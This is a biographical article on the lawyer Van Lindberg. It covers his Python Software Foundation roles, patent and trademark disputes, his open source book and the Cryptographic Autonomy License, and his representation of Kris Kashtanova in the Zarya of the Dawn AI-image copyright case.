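# Van Lindberg: open-source lawyer, Python Software Foundation leader and AI copyright advocate

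## Career: engineer, patent and open-source lawyer, and Python Software Foundation officer

Van Lindberg is an American intellectual property lawyer who worked as a software engineer before he practised law. Programmers know him mostly through the Python programming language. He ran its main US conference and chaired the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit that holds the language's intellectual property. He later served as the PSF's general counsel. He also wrote a 2008 book on intellectual property and open source, and drafted an open source licence, the Cryptographic Autonomy License. Lawyers who work on AI are more likely to know him for representing the artist Kris Kashtanova in an early US dispute over copyright in AI-generated images, or for his 2023 article on generative models and copyright law.

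Four legal terms come up throughout his career. Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel or a computer program, control over who copies, adapts and distributes it. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, even if they came up with it independently. A trademark is a name or sign that tells buyers who is responsible for a product, and its owner can stop others from using it in ways that would confuse them. An open source licence is a copyright licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share a program, on stated conditions. All four can apply to the same program. Copyright covers the code as written, a patent may cover what the code does, a trademark covers the name, and the licence sets out what others may do with the code.

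### Education and employment

Lindberg came to open source in 1994, when a friend introduced him to the free operating system Linux, according to O’Reilly's *Van Lindberg*, his publisher's author page. He earned a bachelor's degree from Brigham Young University in 2003 and a law degree there in 2006, according to Taylor English's *Van Lindberg*, his biography at a law firm he joined much later. Before becoming a lawyer, he worked in research and development at NTT/Verio, an internet hosting company, where he built automation tools and distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), mostly in Python. O’Reilly describes his main work as translating between lawyers and engineers.

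He then practised at Haynes and Boone, a Dallas firm, where he advised businesses and open source groups. He next joined Rackspace, a cloud computing company in San Antonio, as vice president of intellectual property. He held that title by September 2014 and had left by March 2017, when Dykema Cox Smith hired him as senior counsel in its San Antonio office. Igo (2017) reported in *Dykema Cox Smith Lures Former Rackspace VP of IP* that Lindberg returned to private practice because his years inside a company had persuaded him that clients still needed outside lawyers who understood how in-house lawyers think.

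After Dykema, Lindberg was a partner at Taylor English, an Atlanta firm, and was again based in San Antonio. The firm's biography does not include the date he joined, but the firm was publicising his writing on AI by June 2023. By then, in addition to his open source work, he was advising clients on training machine-learning models and generating new works with them. He also founded OSPOCO, a company that sells the services of an open source programme office, the team that manages a business's use of open source code and its dealings with the people who write it. Usually only large companies have such a team.

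Where Lindberg has practised since April 2026 is unconfirmed. Mergr's *Van Lindberg*, an undated entry in a commercial database of deal advisers, lists him as a partner at Taylor Duma (formerly Taylor English Duma), but the firm closed on 31 March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta law firm folds after series of attorney exits* (2026) reports that the firm had about 65 lawyers when it decided to close, down from more than 150 at its largest. It says some were moving to Offit Kurman and others to separate firms, but does not mention Lindberg.

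### Rackspace v. Rotatable Technologies

At Rackspace, Lindberg led the defence against patent assertion entities (pejoratively, "patent trolls"), firms that make no product and earn their money by demanding payment on patents they own. One case concerned the way nearly every smartphone rotates the picture when the user turns the phone on its side.

Rotatable Technologies owned a US patent on a method of rotating windows on a computer display. It had already sued Apple, Electronic Arts, Netflix and others before it sued Rackspace in 2013, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rackspace takes another scalp in its crusade against patent trolls* (2014). Rackspace's mobile apps used standard functions that Apple and the Android project supply to every developer, not a feature Rackspace had written, according to a company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Rackspace Helps Kill A Patent Troll*. Rotatable asked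 for $75,000 to drop the suit. Rackspace refused and requested inter partes review, in which the US patent office reconsiders whether a granted patent is valid.

The review has two stages. First, the challenger files a petition comparing the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid, with earlier patents and publications. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, made up of specialist judges inside the patent office, decides whether the petition has a reasonable chance of success on at least one claim. If it does, the board hears both sides and rules on the claims. The board does not consider whether the challenger infringed the patent.

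Rackspace filed its petition on 12 April 2013, the board took up the case on 1 October, and the proceeding ended on 19 September 2014, according to the case record in GreyB's *Rackspace Hosting, Inc. v. Rotatable Technologies, LLC*. The board held all 18 claims invalid as obvious, meaning that a person skilled in the field could have arrived at them from existing technology without real invention. It also rejected Rotatable's proposed substitute claims. Rotatable was a subsidiary of Empire IP and had asserted no other patent, according to *Rotatable patent invalidated in IPR proceedings*, a notice from RPX, a company that tracks patent suits.

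Before that, Rotatable had offered to drop the suit without payment. Rackspace refused this offer too, so costs alone cannot explain its decision. Lindberg wrote that it was company policy not to pay patent trolls, "even if it costs us more to fight".

Techdirt explained the reasoning behind such a policy. A patent defence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, even when the patent is plainly bad, so a company that considers only the current suit will pay a demand in the tens of thousands. The payment then helps to fund suits against other companies and the purchase of more patents, and it marks the company as one that pays. In a hypothetical case where a defence costs $500,000 and the demand is $75,000, fighting costs $425,000 more than settling. The company recovers that money only if its reputation for fighting deters about six more demands of the same size. Fighting is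 therefore a bad bargain for a company that faces such a suit once in ten years. Rackspace faced them often enough for its general counsel, Alan Schoenbaum, to complain of "a never-ending game of whack-a-troll" when Rotatable sued, as Silicon Hills News reported.

Schoenbaum made the same point about deterrence after another case, in which a court threw out a patent claim as a mere mathematical formula. In a statement published by Red Hat, the software company that had handled the defence, he said the ruling showed that patent owners "can't expect quick settlements on weak claims". The argument is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of suits that were never filed, and the people making the argument were Rackspace's own lawyers. There is also a free-rider problem. When the board cancels a patent, it does so for everyone, so Rackspace paid for a result that benefited every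 other company with a rotating screen. Lindberg seems to have recognised this, as he ended by urging other companies to fight too, and said that without changes in the law there was no other way to stop the suits.

A commenter on Techdirt's article defended patent licensing firms, arguing that an individual inventor seldom has the millions needed to bring a product to market, or to sue a large company that uses the invention without paying, and that a licensing firm and its lawyers will take on that cost and risk. The argument is good when the patent is valid, but Rotatable's was not. One victory cannot show how many of these suits resemble Rotatable's. Inter partes review also does not help every defendant. Another commenter pointed out that disputes are more often about whether anyone infringed a valid patent, and a defendant in that position has to pay for expert witnesses and, often,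 a trial.

After he left, Lindberg continued to warn about abuse of patent law, telling Igo in 2017 that it was a growing problem, especially in Texas. By then he had also represented companies in patent board proceedings, as World IP Review noted when Dykema hired him.

### Offices in open source foundations

Rackspace built much of its business on open source software, and Lindberg represented the company before two organisations that look after such software, the Linux Foundation and the OpenStack Foundation. The OpenStack Foundation at the time oversaw a widely used set of programs for running a cloud service. Lindberg also sat on the advisory board of Docker, Inc., whose software packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine. General Counsel News' *IP Veteran Van Lindberg Joins Dykema Cox Smith’s San Antonio Office* (2017) lists these roles. Lindberg has since written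 that he was a member of OpenStack's board.

His service to Python began earlier and lasted longer. The Python Software Foundation's *Current and Past PSF Officers & Board Members* lists him as PyCon chair from 2009 to 2011, in charge of organising PyCon US, the language's main American conference. It also lists him as vice chairman for two months from April 2012, and then as chairman until 2016. The chairman leads the board and speaks for it in public. He was vice chairman again from 2016 to 2019, and also became general counsel, the foundation's chief legal adviser, in 2016.

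The directors stand for election every year and manage the foundation's business, which includes answering questions about trademarks and licences (Python Software Foundation, *Board of Directors for 2011-2012*, 2011). Much of the work is small and regular. At one monthly meeting in 2023, the board approved $9,000 for a regional conference in Vancouver and $1,780 for an education summit in Rwanda, and discussed a proposed European law on software security.

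Accounts differ on when he joined the board, but 2012 is the best-supported date. Taylor English's biography dates his membership from 2007, which was probably when he began to volunteer. The foundation's own list shows him as a director only from 2012, and he was not among the thirteen directors members re-elected in April 2011. When he left in 2023, the Python Software Foundation's *Thank You for Many Years of Service, Van!* (2023) credited him with 16 years of service, including 11 on the board, which also points to 2012. The farewell credits him with three years as PyCon chair, but the foundation's list shows only two annual terms.

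### The Python trademark dispute of 2013

Veber, a small British hosting company, had owned the web address python.co.uk for thirteen years and mostly used it to forward visitors to its other sites. Then it decided to sell servers under the name Python and applied for a Community trade mark, a registration valid throughout the European Union. This would have given it the sole right to the name for software, servers and web hosting. The PSF had registered the name in the United States in 2004 (Fontana, 2013, *The Python trademark dispute*), but it was badly placed to object because its own European application was still pending.

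On 14 February 2013 Lindberg, signing as chairman, appealed to Python's users for help. He wrote that the foundation had contacted Veber repeatedly and that "they blew us off". The PSF had hired lawyers in Britain and was opposing the application. Without a registration, it had to rely on rights built up through some twenty years of use, and it had to prove that use across Europe. A trademark depends on what customers understand by a name, so their testimony is legal evidence. Lindberg asked people whose employers had an office in the EU for a letter on company paper saying how the company used Python, how it recognised the name as coming only from the PSF, and why it would find another firm's use of the name confusing. He also asked for copies of books, conference programmes and job advertisements that used the word, and for money, since the opposition would cost tens of thousands of dollars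 and the foundation had never before taken legal action to protect Python's intellectual property.

Hundreds of letters arrived within days. Some supporters sent Veber threats, and the company claimed it had suffered denial-of-service attacks, in which floods of traffic knock a server offline. The PSF asked for civility the day after its first appeal. Lindberg repeated the request in a later update, warning that threats would hurt Python itself and announcing that the foundation was negotiating with Veber's head.

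Veber's managing director, Tim Poultney, said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Python Trademark Filer Ignorant of Python?* that he regretted choosing the name without asking his technical staff, who could have told him how programmers would react. According to Slashdot's summary, which mocks him throughout, he also regarded the PSF as a hostile American company. His view had some basis, since a foreign organisation with no European registration was asking a British firm to give up a name it had used in its web address since about 2000. But the PSF had reason to object, because customers could easily have assumed that Veber's "Python cloud servers" came with the Python language installed. PythonAnywhere's *The Python trademark in Europe* observed that they might or might not have.

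The two sides settled on 18 March 2013, 32 days after the appeal. According to the Python Software Foundation (2013), Veber withdrew its application, agreed to support the foundation's use of the name, and promised to rename its cloud servers and backup service. Lindberg thanked the company for recognising the Python name "without protracted negotiations". Poultney said the agreement would remove potential confusion between the language and his services.

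Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, thought the campaign had "undoubtedly" helped to bring about a quick settlement. He was not neutral, since Red Hat had sent the PSF one of the letters, but Poultney's own remarks support his view. By the time of the interview, Poultney had concluded that only one outcome was possible. Because the dispute was settled quickly, no tribunal decided whether two decades of unregistered use would have been enough to defeat Veber's application. Fontana, who sympathised with the PSF, also raised an issue that the settlement did not address. Several independent groups have written their own software for running Python programs, and it is unclear how far the owner of a language's name should be able to control what they call it.

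### General counsel, 2016 to 2023

Lindberg kept working on trademarks after he gave up the chair. As general counsel he worked on the foundation's trademark policy, licence and contributor agreements, in which programmers give the PSF permission to distribute the code they submit. He also helped the volunteers who handle trademark questions and advised members on patents and cryptocurrency. During his time there, the PSF grew from a volunteer group without employees to an organisation with nine staff. Thomas Wouters, who chaired the board in 2023, called Lindberg "fundamental to the professionalisation of the Foundation" and "a shining example of volunteer effort". The second phrase suggests that he took no fee as counsel, though the foundation's farewell does not state the terms.

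Lindberg left the Python Software Foundation's board in early 2023. The foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Feb. 15, 2023* (2023) record him at the February meeting. By the next meeting, the board had twelve members instead of thirteen, and he was no longer one of them (*PSF Meeting Minutes for March 17, 2023*, 2023). On 13 April, the foundation announced that he had stepped down as both director and general counsel. Its list of officers still shows him in both posts "to present", but the list stops at the 2022–23 term.

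He later stood for the board of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it. In his candidate statement, he cited 15 years of experience with open source boards and his experience of taking a licence of his own through the organisation's approval process. He most wanted to work on what he saw as the growing misuse of the term "open source" for AI systems.

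## What he argued about open source: the 2008 book and the licence he drafted

Lindberg's central claim is that open source depends on intellectual property law. Programmers can attach conditions to an open source licence only because they own the copyright in their code. In an O'Reilly press release, Lindberg called it "absolutely wrong" to see open source as the opposite of intellectual property.

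Copyleft shows most clearly how open-source licences depend on copyright. It requires that changed versions, when shared, carry the same freedoms as the original. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A company that sells a device running a modified kernel must offer buyers the source code, the text that programmers read and edit. If it refuses, the kernel's authors can enforce the licence by suing for copyright infringement.

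### The book and its readers

*Intellectual Property and Open Source* (Lindberg, 2008) explains intellectual property law to programmers, system administrators and graphic designers. Eight chapters introduce patents, copyright, trademarks, trade secrets, contracts and the economics behind them. Six more are a practical handbook on what an employer owns, which licence to choose, how to accept other people's code, what the GPL requires, how to reverse engineer a program lawfully and how to set up a non-profit.

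Lindberg compares the law to a program more than 200 years old, written by committees and patched ever since by legislatures and courts. He likens a patent to a regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text, because nobody knows quite what it will match until someone runs it. He compares a contract to a version control system in which each group keeps its own copy of the code, because a contract lets the parties write their own local law. Lindberg admits that the comparison with code has a limit. A computer runs the same program the same way each time, but he thought the best predictor of a copyright ruling was which side had the stronger political and economic interests behind it.

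The handbook covers who owns a patch, a small change that an outsider sends to a project. If a volunteer sends forty lines of original code and the maintainer adds them, the volunteer still owns the copyright, because US law requires a signed document to transfer it. If the volunteer wrote the code as part of a job, the employer owns the copyright instead. Roy Johnson noted in his review for Mantex that many employment agreements also cover work in an unrelated field. After a few years, a project may contain code from hundreds of owners and may need consent from each of them to change its licence.

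Lindberg therefore recommended that projects ask contributors to sign an agreement, or even to assign their copyright. A single owner can easily change the licence and can sell the code on commercial terms. In *Intellectual Property and Open Source*, a review for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2008) thought this was good advice for a project controlled by a company but less suitable for a community project. He also rejected Lindberg's claim that a project needs a single copyright owner to defend its code in court. The Linux kernel has a great many owners, and its developers had repeatedly enforced its licence. Lindberg gave BusyBox as an example of a project with only two owners, but it contained copyright notices from far more. Projects can therefore weigh the convenience of a single owner against the contributors they may lose by asking for signatures.

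Corbet found a more serious slip in the chapter on copyright. Lindberg explained that any joint owner may license the whole work to others, then wrote a few pages later that the Linux kernel's developers own it jointly. If both were true, any one developer could release the kernel on closed terms. Corbet hoped Lindberg did not mean this.

Lindberg and Corbet also differed over whether a licence is a contract, which affects what an author can win in court. Breaking a contract usually means owing money for the loss, which is hard to show when the software was free. If someone infringes copyright by acting outside a copyright licence, a court can order them to stop. Lindberg treated licences as contracts in general but called the GPL a "Schrödinger's license" whose nature no court had settled. Corbet noted that an appeals court ruling in a case about model railway software had since made the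 copyright reading far more likely.

Corbet also complained that the book covered only US law and didn't explain what to do when someone violates a project's licence, a strange omission from a guide to "protecting code". He still thought it was valuable and explained the basics more clearly than anything before it. Johnson found it "amazingly thorough" but wished it had a glossary.

### Do markets reward new knowledge?

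The book opens with the standard economic case for intellectual property. New knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A rival who copies a product can undercut the person who paid to develop it, and people who foresee this will invest less in new work. Copyright and patents address this by letting creators exclude copiers for a time. Lindberg overstated the premise when he wrote that normal markets "do not provide incentives" to create and share new knowledge.

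In August 2008 a contributor to the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, who was reviewing the book for Ars Technica, called this "simply untrue". Restaurants, for example, keep inventing dishes that any competitor may copy. But the reviewer guessed that Lindberg had meant that markets give too little incentive, and accepted that most scholars held this view, as did the reviewer. The objection therefore refutes Lindberg's wording but not his premise, since the case for copyright requires only that the incentive be too small. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, however, deny that there is a shortfall for the law to correct.

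Lindberg also wrote that stronger protection had encouraged heavy investment, and that intellectual property was the most valuable part of most American businesses. The reviewer answered that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and cited an estimate by James Bessen and Michael Meurer that patents earned about $15 billion a year in the 1990s, or 0.15 per cent of a $10 trillion economy. The reviewer put patents and copyright together at not much more than 5 per cent of the economy. Lindberg gave no figures for his sweeping claim about the value of intellectual property, but the reviewer's figures do not quite refute it, because they leave out trademarks and trade secrets, which Lindberg counts as intellectual property and which matter to almost every firm.

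The reviewer's best point was that the book's readers, open source programmers, had built Linux, the Apache web server and the Firefox browser without patents. The reviewer thought copyright had played a peripheral role at most. Lindberg can answer that copyright makes copyleft enforceable. That explains how Linux stays open but not why thousands of people wrote it, which the book's economic theory does little to explain either.

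### Testimony to Congress in 2013

Five years later, Lindberg took part in a congressional review of copyright. The House Judiciary Committee's *Innovation in America (Part I and II)* (2014) records two hearings, one for copyright owners on 25 July 2013 and one for technology companies on 1 August. Lindberg spoke at the second for Rackspace, which had started the open source cloud software OpenStack with NASA. Witnesses praised open source, and Linux Today singled out Lindberg for his points about the drawbacks of copyright law.

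He objected mainly to the misuse of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This 1998 law protects a hosting company from liability for its customers' infringements if, among other things, the company promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. Lindberg said that some of the removal requests were "not really meant to stop copyright infringement", according to OStatic's *Tech Execs Visit Capitol Hill to Talk Copyrights* (2013). The law makes such abuse easy because a host loses little by removing lawful material but loses its protection if it ignores a complaint that turns out to be valid. He also called patent trolls "a massive problem for our industry".

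Copyright owners had described the opposite problem a week earlier. Sandra Aistars of the Copyright Alliance told the subcommittee about Eric Hart, a prop maker who had taken more than 500 photographs for his first book. Pirate sites offered the book free as soon as it came out. A quick takedown procedure is one of the few remedies an author like Hart can afford, so any fix for false complaints that also slows down honest ones would hurt him.

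Nathan Seidle, another witness on Lindberg's panel, offered evidence on the premise of Lindberg's book. His company, SparkFun, sold more than 450 electronic products without patents and had revenues of $28 million. Competitors copied a new product within about twelve weeks, so he relied on having the next one ready. His example shows that a head start can be reward enough where products are cheap to develop, but it does not help a film studio or a drug company, whose costs take years to recover.

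### The Cryptographic Autonomy License

In the 2008 book, Lindberg warned programmers against writing their own licences. In February 2019 he published the first draft of his own licence, the Cryptographic Autonomy License (CAL). According to Taylor English, he gave a talk the same month on how far copyleft may reach.

His client was Holo, whose Holochain software runs applications on users' own devices, without a central server. Each user has a private cryptographic key, a secret number used to prove their identity and authorise their actions. Holochain's *Understanding the Cryptographic Autonomy License* gives the example of a currency application whose developer secretly keeps a copy of every user's key. The developer could spend anyone's money at any time, and few users could detect it. The GPL would not help them, because having all the source code would not give them control of their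 accounts.

Lindberg saw a similar gap in ordinary web services. The GPL requires people to share a program's source code only when they distribute copies, so a company that just runs the program on its own servers does not have to share the source. The Affero GPL (AGPL) closes part of this gap by requiring a company that modifies a program to offer the source to people who use it over a network. But this requirement does not apply to unmodified programs or cover users' data.

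Under the CAL, a company that runs a photo-sharing service for the public would have these duties, according to the final text in Chestek (2020), in *For approval*:

- It must offer each user the program's source code, whether or not it has changed the program.
- It must give each user a free copy of their own data in a common electronic format.
- It may not use keys, other technical measures or contract terms to stop users from running their own copy of the program with that data.

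The licence defines "user data" narrowly. The data must go into or come out of the program, the user must need it to use the program in substantially the same way elsewhere, and the user must have a claim to it, for instance because they own or created it. A user's photos would qualify, but not the server's log of visits. The company may close the service at any time, and someone who runs the program privately has no duties to anyone.

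Lindberg also wrote the CAL to avoid the question his book had left open. Its rules are both promises in a contract and conditions of a copyright licence, so the program's owner can sue on either ground. Users can also ask a court to order the company to keep its promises, even though they own no copyright in the program.

### The dispute at the Open Source Initiative

Lindberg submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in April 2019. The first draft applied the right of "public performance", which lets a songwriter charge for a concert, to software that people use over a network. It also extended copyleft to application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of commands that programs use to call on one another. A company that wrote a program from scratch to respond to the same commands would have had to release it on compatible terms.

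Many in the open source community disliked this, because much free software began as independent rewriting. Oracle was then suing Google for copying the interface of the Java language, and the OSI had signed a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing against copyright in APIs. Henrik Ingo, a reviewer on the OSI's mailing list, warned that Oracle's lawyers could cite an approved CAL as evidence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *April 2019 License-Review Summary* (2019). Lindberg replied that he was using legal terms that already applied to software, and that he thought the courts were unlikely to abolish copyright in APIs. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021 under fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and did not decide whether copyright covers APIs.

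The Open Source Initiative's *Rationale Cryptographic Autonomy License* (2019) explains why its licence committee recommended against the first draft. The draft used "public performance", a term of US law that foreign courts might read differently, and it made special allowance for European privacy law but not for similar laws elsewhere. Committee members also could not agree on whether an open source licence may require anyone to hand over data.

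Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI in 1998, was certain that an open source licence may not impose the CAL's condition on users' data. In *For Approval*, Perens (2019) appealed to "freedom 0", the Free Software Foundation's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Under the CAL, a company cannot run a program as a service and keep its users' data to itself, even if it has not changed a line of the code. Perens accused Lindberg of redefining freedom to include data at someone else's expense. He wrote that the same reasoning could be used to demand free hardware, since nobody can run a program without it. He also thought people should be able to run open source software without hiring a lawyer to read the licence.

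Lindberg answered that every copyleft licence limits one person's freedom to protect another's. The GPL makes a distributor hand over source code, and the CAL makes a service provider hand over source code and data. He found it striking that Perens's examples all amounted to a company's freedom to lock up its users' data. In response to the hardware analogy, Ingo pointed out that the draft covered only data in which users already had a legal interest, whereas nobody has a prior claim to a free computer.

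Perens replied that owning data does not give someone a legal right to demand a copy, and that the licence created this right. Lindberg agreed and said he meant to fill that gap. European law already gives people a right to copies of their personal data, so the clause adds less there than in countries without such a law.

Both men described the licence accurately. The CAL restricts how a company may run an unmodified program, which the AGPL does not. They disagreed about whose freedom counts when one person runs a program on behalf of another. Freedom 0 dates from a time when people usually ran programs for themselves. Perens quoted Ingo's view that Lindberg had "a quite strong argument" on this point, though Ingo also called the subject a can of worms and did not take a side.

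Ingo raised a difficulty that Lindberg answered less well. Lindberg had said the licence places no legal burden on ordinary users, only on those who provide a service to others. But in peer-to-peer software such as Holochain, users' devices serve one another, so an ordinary user may also be a provider. The final text limits the duty to data the provider holds and can use with the program. That makes the burden light, but a user would still have to know about the duty.

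Lindberg dropped the public performance wording and the European clause, and narrowed the definition of user data at the committee's request. The licence's copyleft still applies to APIs wherever local copyright law does. In January 2020, with approval looking likely, Perens gave up his OSI membership, writing in *For approval* (2020) that the organisation was heading towards a licence that "isn't freedom respecting". An anonymous critic told The Register that Lindberg had lobbied OSI directors in private, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative Co-Founder Bruce Perens Resigns*. Lindberg said he had discussed only procedure with them and had argued the substance in public. Pamela Chestek, who chaired the licence committee, denied that anyone had decided the matter in advance.

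Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, asked whether Holo would obey its own licence. The owner of a program needs no licence to use it, so if Holo collected broad rights from outside contributors, as Lindberg's book had advised projects to do, it could withhold its users' data while forbidding everyone else to do the same. In response to a similar objection, Chestek's committee said that companies had exploited other copyleft licences in this way for over a decade and that the benefit to users outweighed the risk.

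The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved the fourth version of the CAL in February 2020, after more than 350 emails. It later explained that one participant in a peer-to-peer network could impair the system by withholding data, and that existing licences did not prevent this. Lindberg had therefore established that an open source licence may require the return of users' data. However, the OSI's *Approved* calls the CAL a special-purpose licence and does not recommend it outside its field.

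### "Open source" AI

Lindberg's undated candidate statement for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board is almost certainly from the 2024 election, because he wrote that Chestek's term would end the following year and she had won a three-year seat in 2022. He lost. The OSI's *Results of 2024 elections of OSI board of directors* (2024) lists Thierry Carrez, Josh Berkus and Chris Aniszczyk as the winners.

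The OSI was then working on a definition of open source AI. Lindberg supported the work but argued that nobody had to wait for it, because "we know enough to know" that some systems sold as open source do not qualify. He named none, but he could have meant systems like Meta's Llama 2. Its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the Open Source Definition has always ruled out discrimination against particular groups. Developers expect to be able to build on a product labelled "open source" without asking anyone, and they can't rely on that if sellers use the term loosely.

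In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell doubts that the OSI should police the term "open source". He points out that the original definition never mentions the OSI, so a licence could be open source without its approval. The AI definition, which the OSI published in October 2024, requires that a model's code, its weights (the numbers set during training) and information about its training data all come under "OSI-approved" terms. A model released entirely under a new licence that permits any use would not qualify until the OSI approved that licence. Mitchell also questions whether anyone needs to police a vague marketing term, and observes that AI companies ignored the criticism. His objection to the OSI's authority is a good one, but it does not refute Lindberg's narrower claim, which rests on the older definition and on licences that plainly break it.

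The OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI remains in place in 2026 but is still contested, partly because it does not require developers to release the training data itself. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW, a single licence for a model's weights, data, code and documentation. The review was still open late that month. Software licences do not fit models well, partly because weights may have no copyright to license if, as Lindberg argues, they are not creative expression.

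The CAL has become a precedent in that review. Anyone who sues a supplier for copyright infringement over an OpenMDW model loses the right to use the model. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, defended this clause for the Linux Foundation partly by noting that the CAL also ends the rights of users who sue, though it does so only for patent suits. Chestek, who opposes the clause, considers that difference decisive, because a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists but infringes copyright only by copying someone's work.

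## Who is the author of an AI-generated image: the Zarya of the Dawn case

Lindberg's best-known client is Kris Kashtanova, an artist who made the eighteen-page comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022. Kashtanova wrote the story and produced the pictures with Midjourney, a service that generates images from a written description, or prompt. Two rules of US law governed the case. The human authorship requirement limits copyright to what a human being created, and the author must also have contributed a modicum of creativity, meaning a small amount of creative choice. The dispute was over who, if anyone, was the author of the pictures, since nobody doubted that a person had written the text.

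### Registration and partial cancellation

The US Copyright Office decides, subject to the courts, which copyright claims can be registered. American authors have copyright without registering, but usually have to register before suing for infringement. The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* on 15 September 2022. Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram, and officials learned from the publicity that the pictures came from Midjourney. Kashtanova said they had been open about this, but the Office disagreed. On 28 October it warned that it might cancel the registration and asked for evidence of "substantial human involvement", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration*.

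Lindberg replied for Kashtanova on 21 November. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* describes the two alternative arguments in Lindberg's letter. The first was that Kashtanova was the author of the whole comic, including the pictures, because Midjourney was only a tool. The second was that, even if the Office rejected the first, Kashtanova had written the text and had chosen and arranged the pictures, which was enough to register the comic as a compilation.

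On 23 January 2023, a computer error caused a new public database that the Office was testing to show the registration as cancelled. Kashtanova heard about it from a friend and wrote online that at least artists now had clarity. But the Office said the next day that it had not yet decided.

On 21 February, the Copyright Office rejected Lindberg's first argument and accepted his second. It cancelled the original certificate and issued a narrower one. The new certificate covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and pictures, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*. Someone can therefore print a single unedited Midjourney picture from the comic on a T-shirt without infringing Kashtanova's copyright, although a publisher who reprints the comic's pages would infringe it.

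Kashtanova had also edited two of the pictures in Photoshop. The Office found the changes to one too slight to qualify for copyright, and did not rule on the other because it had not seen the unedited version.

### The Copyright Office's case

The Copyright Office refused to grant copyright in the pictures because it thought Kashtanova had not controlled them. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* quotes the Office as writing that "it is not possible to predict what Midjourney will create ahead of time." Miller Nash, another law firm, quotes the Office's conclusion that the "significant distance" between what users ask for and what they get leaves them too little control over the pictures to be the "master mind" behind them. Courts have used "master mind" for the person with creative control of a work.

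The Office therefore treated a prompt as a suggestion. If a collector tells a painter to paint a ship in a storm at dusk, the painter is the author of the picture, because the painter decides where every wave goes. The collector does not become an author by rejecting five versions and accepting the sixth.

The Office has since made the argument at greater length in a suit brought by Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) starts from the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. The Supreme Court has described an author as someone who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". In the Office's view, the user of Midjourney supplies an idea that the software translates into expression.

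Its evidence is that one prompt gives very different pictures. The Zarya file contains four images that Midjourney made from the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy". The images differ in pose, angle, lighting and flooring. Several of the rabbits have upright ears, one is missing an ear, and at least one looks miserable. Another prompt in the file was for an elderly woman with curly hair, shown as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The woman in the resulting picture is not elderly, and the setting is generic science fiction.

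Midjourney's instructions support the Office's position. The company advised users to keep prompts short and warned that the software would randomise anything they left out. It also warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

The Office does not treat persistence as evidence of authorship. Kashtanova described using hundreds or thousands of prompts, and Allen used at least 624. Midjourney returned four images each time, so Allen had about 2,500 to choose from, not counting variations. The Office sees this as evidence of how little control he had. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work does not earn copyright, so the hours he spent cannot help his claim.

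### Lindberg's reply

Lindberg responded within four days of the decision in *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art*, an article in IPWatchdog. He argued that the Office had used the wrong test, because the law requires a person to contribute a modicum of creativity but does not require them to foresee the result. In his view, officials should have looked at what Kashtanova put into Midjourney instead of how predictable the output was.

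He gave examples of art that depends on chance. Jackson Pollock could not predict how paint would drip onto his canvases. In John Cage's *4'33"* the musicians play nothing, and the audience hears whatever sounds occur in the room. Photographers have taken famous pictures by accident and still own the copyright.

Lindberg also thought the Office had its facts wrong. Someone who types "cute purple dinosaur" into Midjourney gets pictures of cute purple dinosaurs, not motorcycles or clouds, and a more specific prompt gives the artist more control. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Comic Art Dispute Leaves Copyright Protections Open-Ended*, he complained that the Office treated prompts as "words in the wind", when Kashtanova had "directed the lighting, the content, the setting, the scenery, the feel". Kashtanova had also worked towards each picture in stages, choosing the most promising result, changing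 the prompt and trying again.

The way Midjourney works partly supports both sides. It uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove random noise from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The prompt influences every step, so a prompt for a purple dinosaur produces a purple one. The starting noise determines much of what the prompt doesn't specify, such as which way the dinosaur faces. With the same prompt, noise and settings, the model will produce nearly the same picture again. The results surprise users because they don't normally choose the noise and couldn't tell what picture it would lead to if they did.

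Lindberg had the better argument about prediction. Morrison Foerster, which later acted for Kashtanova, also argued that control differs from prediction, since people can predict much that they do not control, and artists often control work whose outcome they cannot predict. The Office has since changed its position, saying in the Allen case that randomness "is not itself a bar to registration" and treating it only as a sign of how much of a picture came from the software.

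His examples support his argument less well on the question of control. Pollock's paint fell unpredictably, but he threw it himself and could respond to each splash with another. Cage's piece may even support the Copyright Office's position. If Cage had copyright in *4'33"*, it covered the score, which is a set of instructions, not the sounds a particular audience made. By the same reasoning, Kashtanova might own the wording of a long prompt but not the picture it produced.

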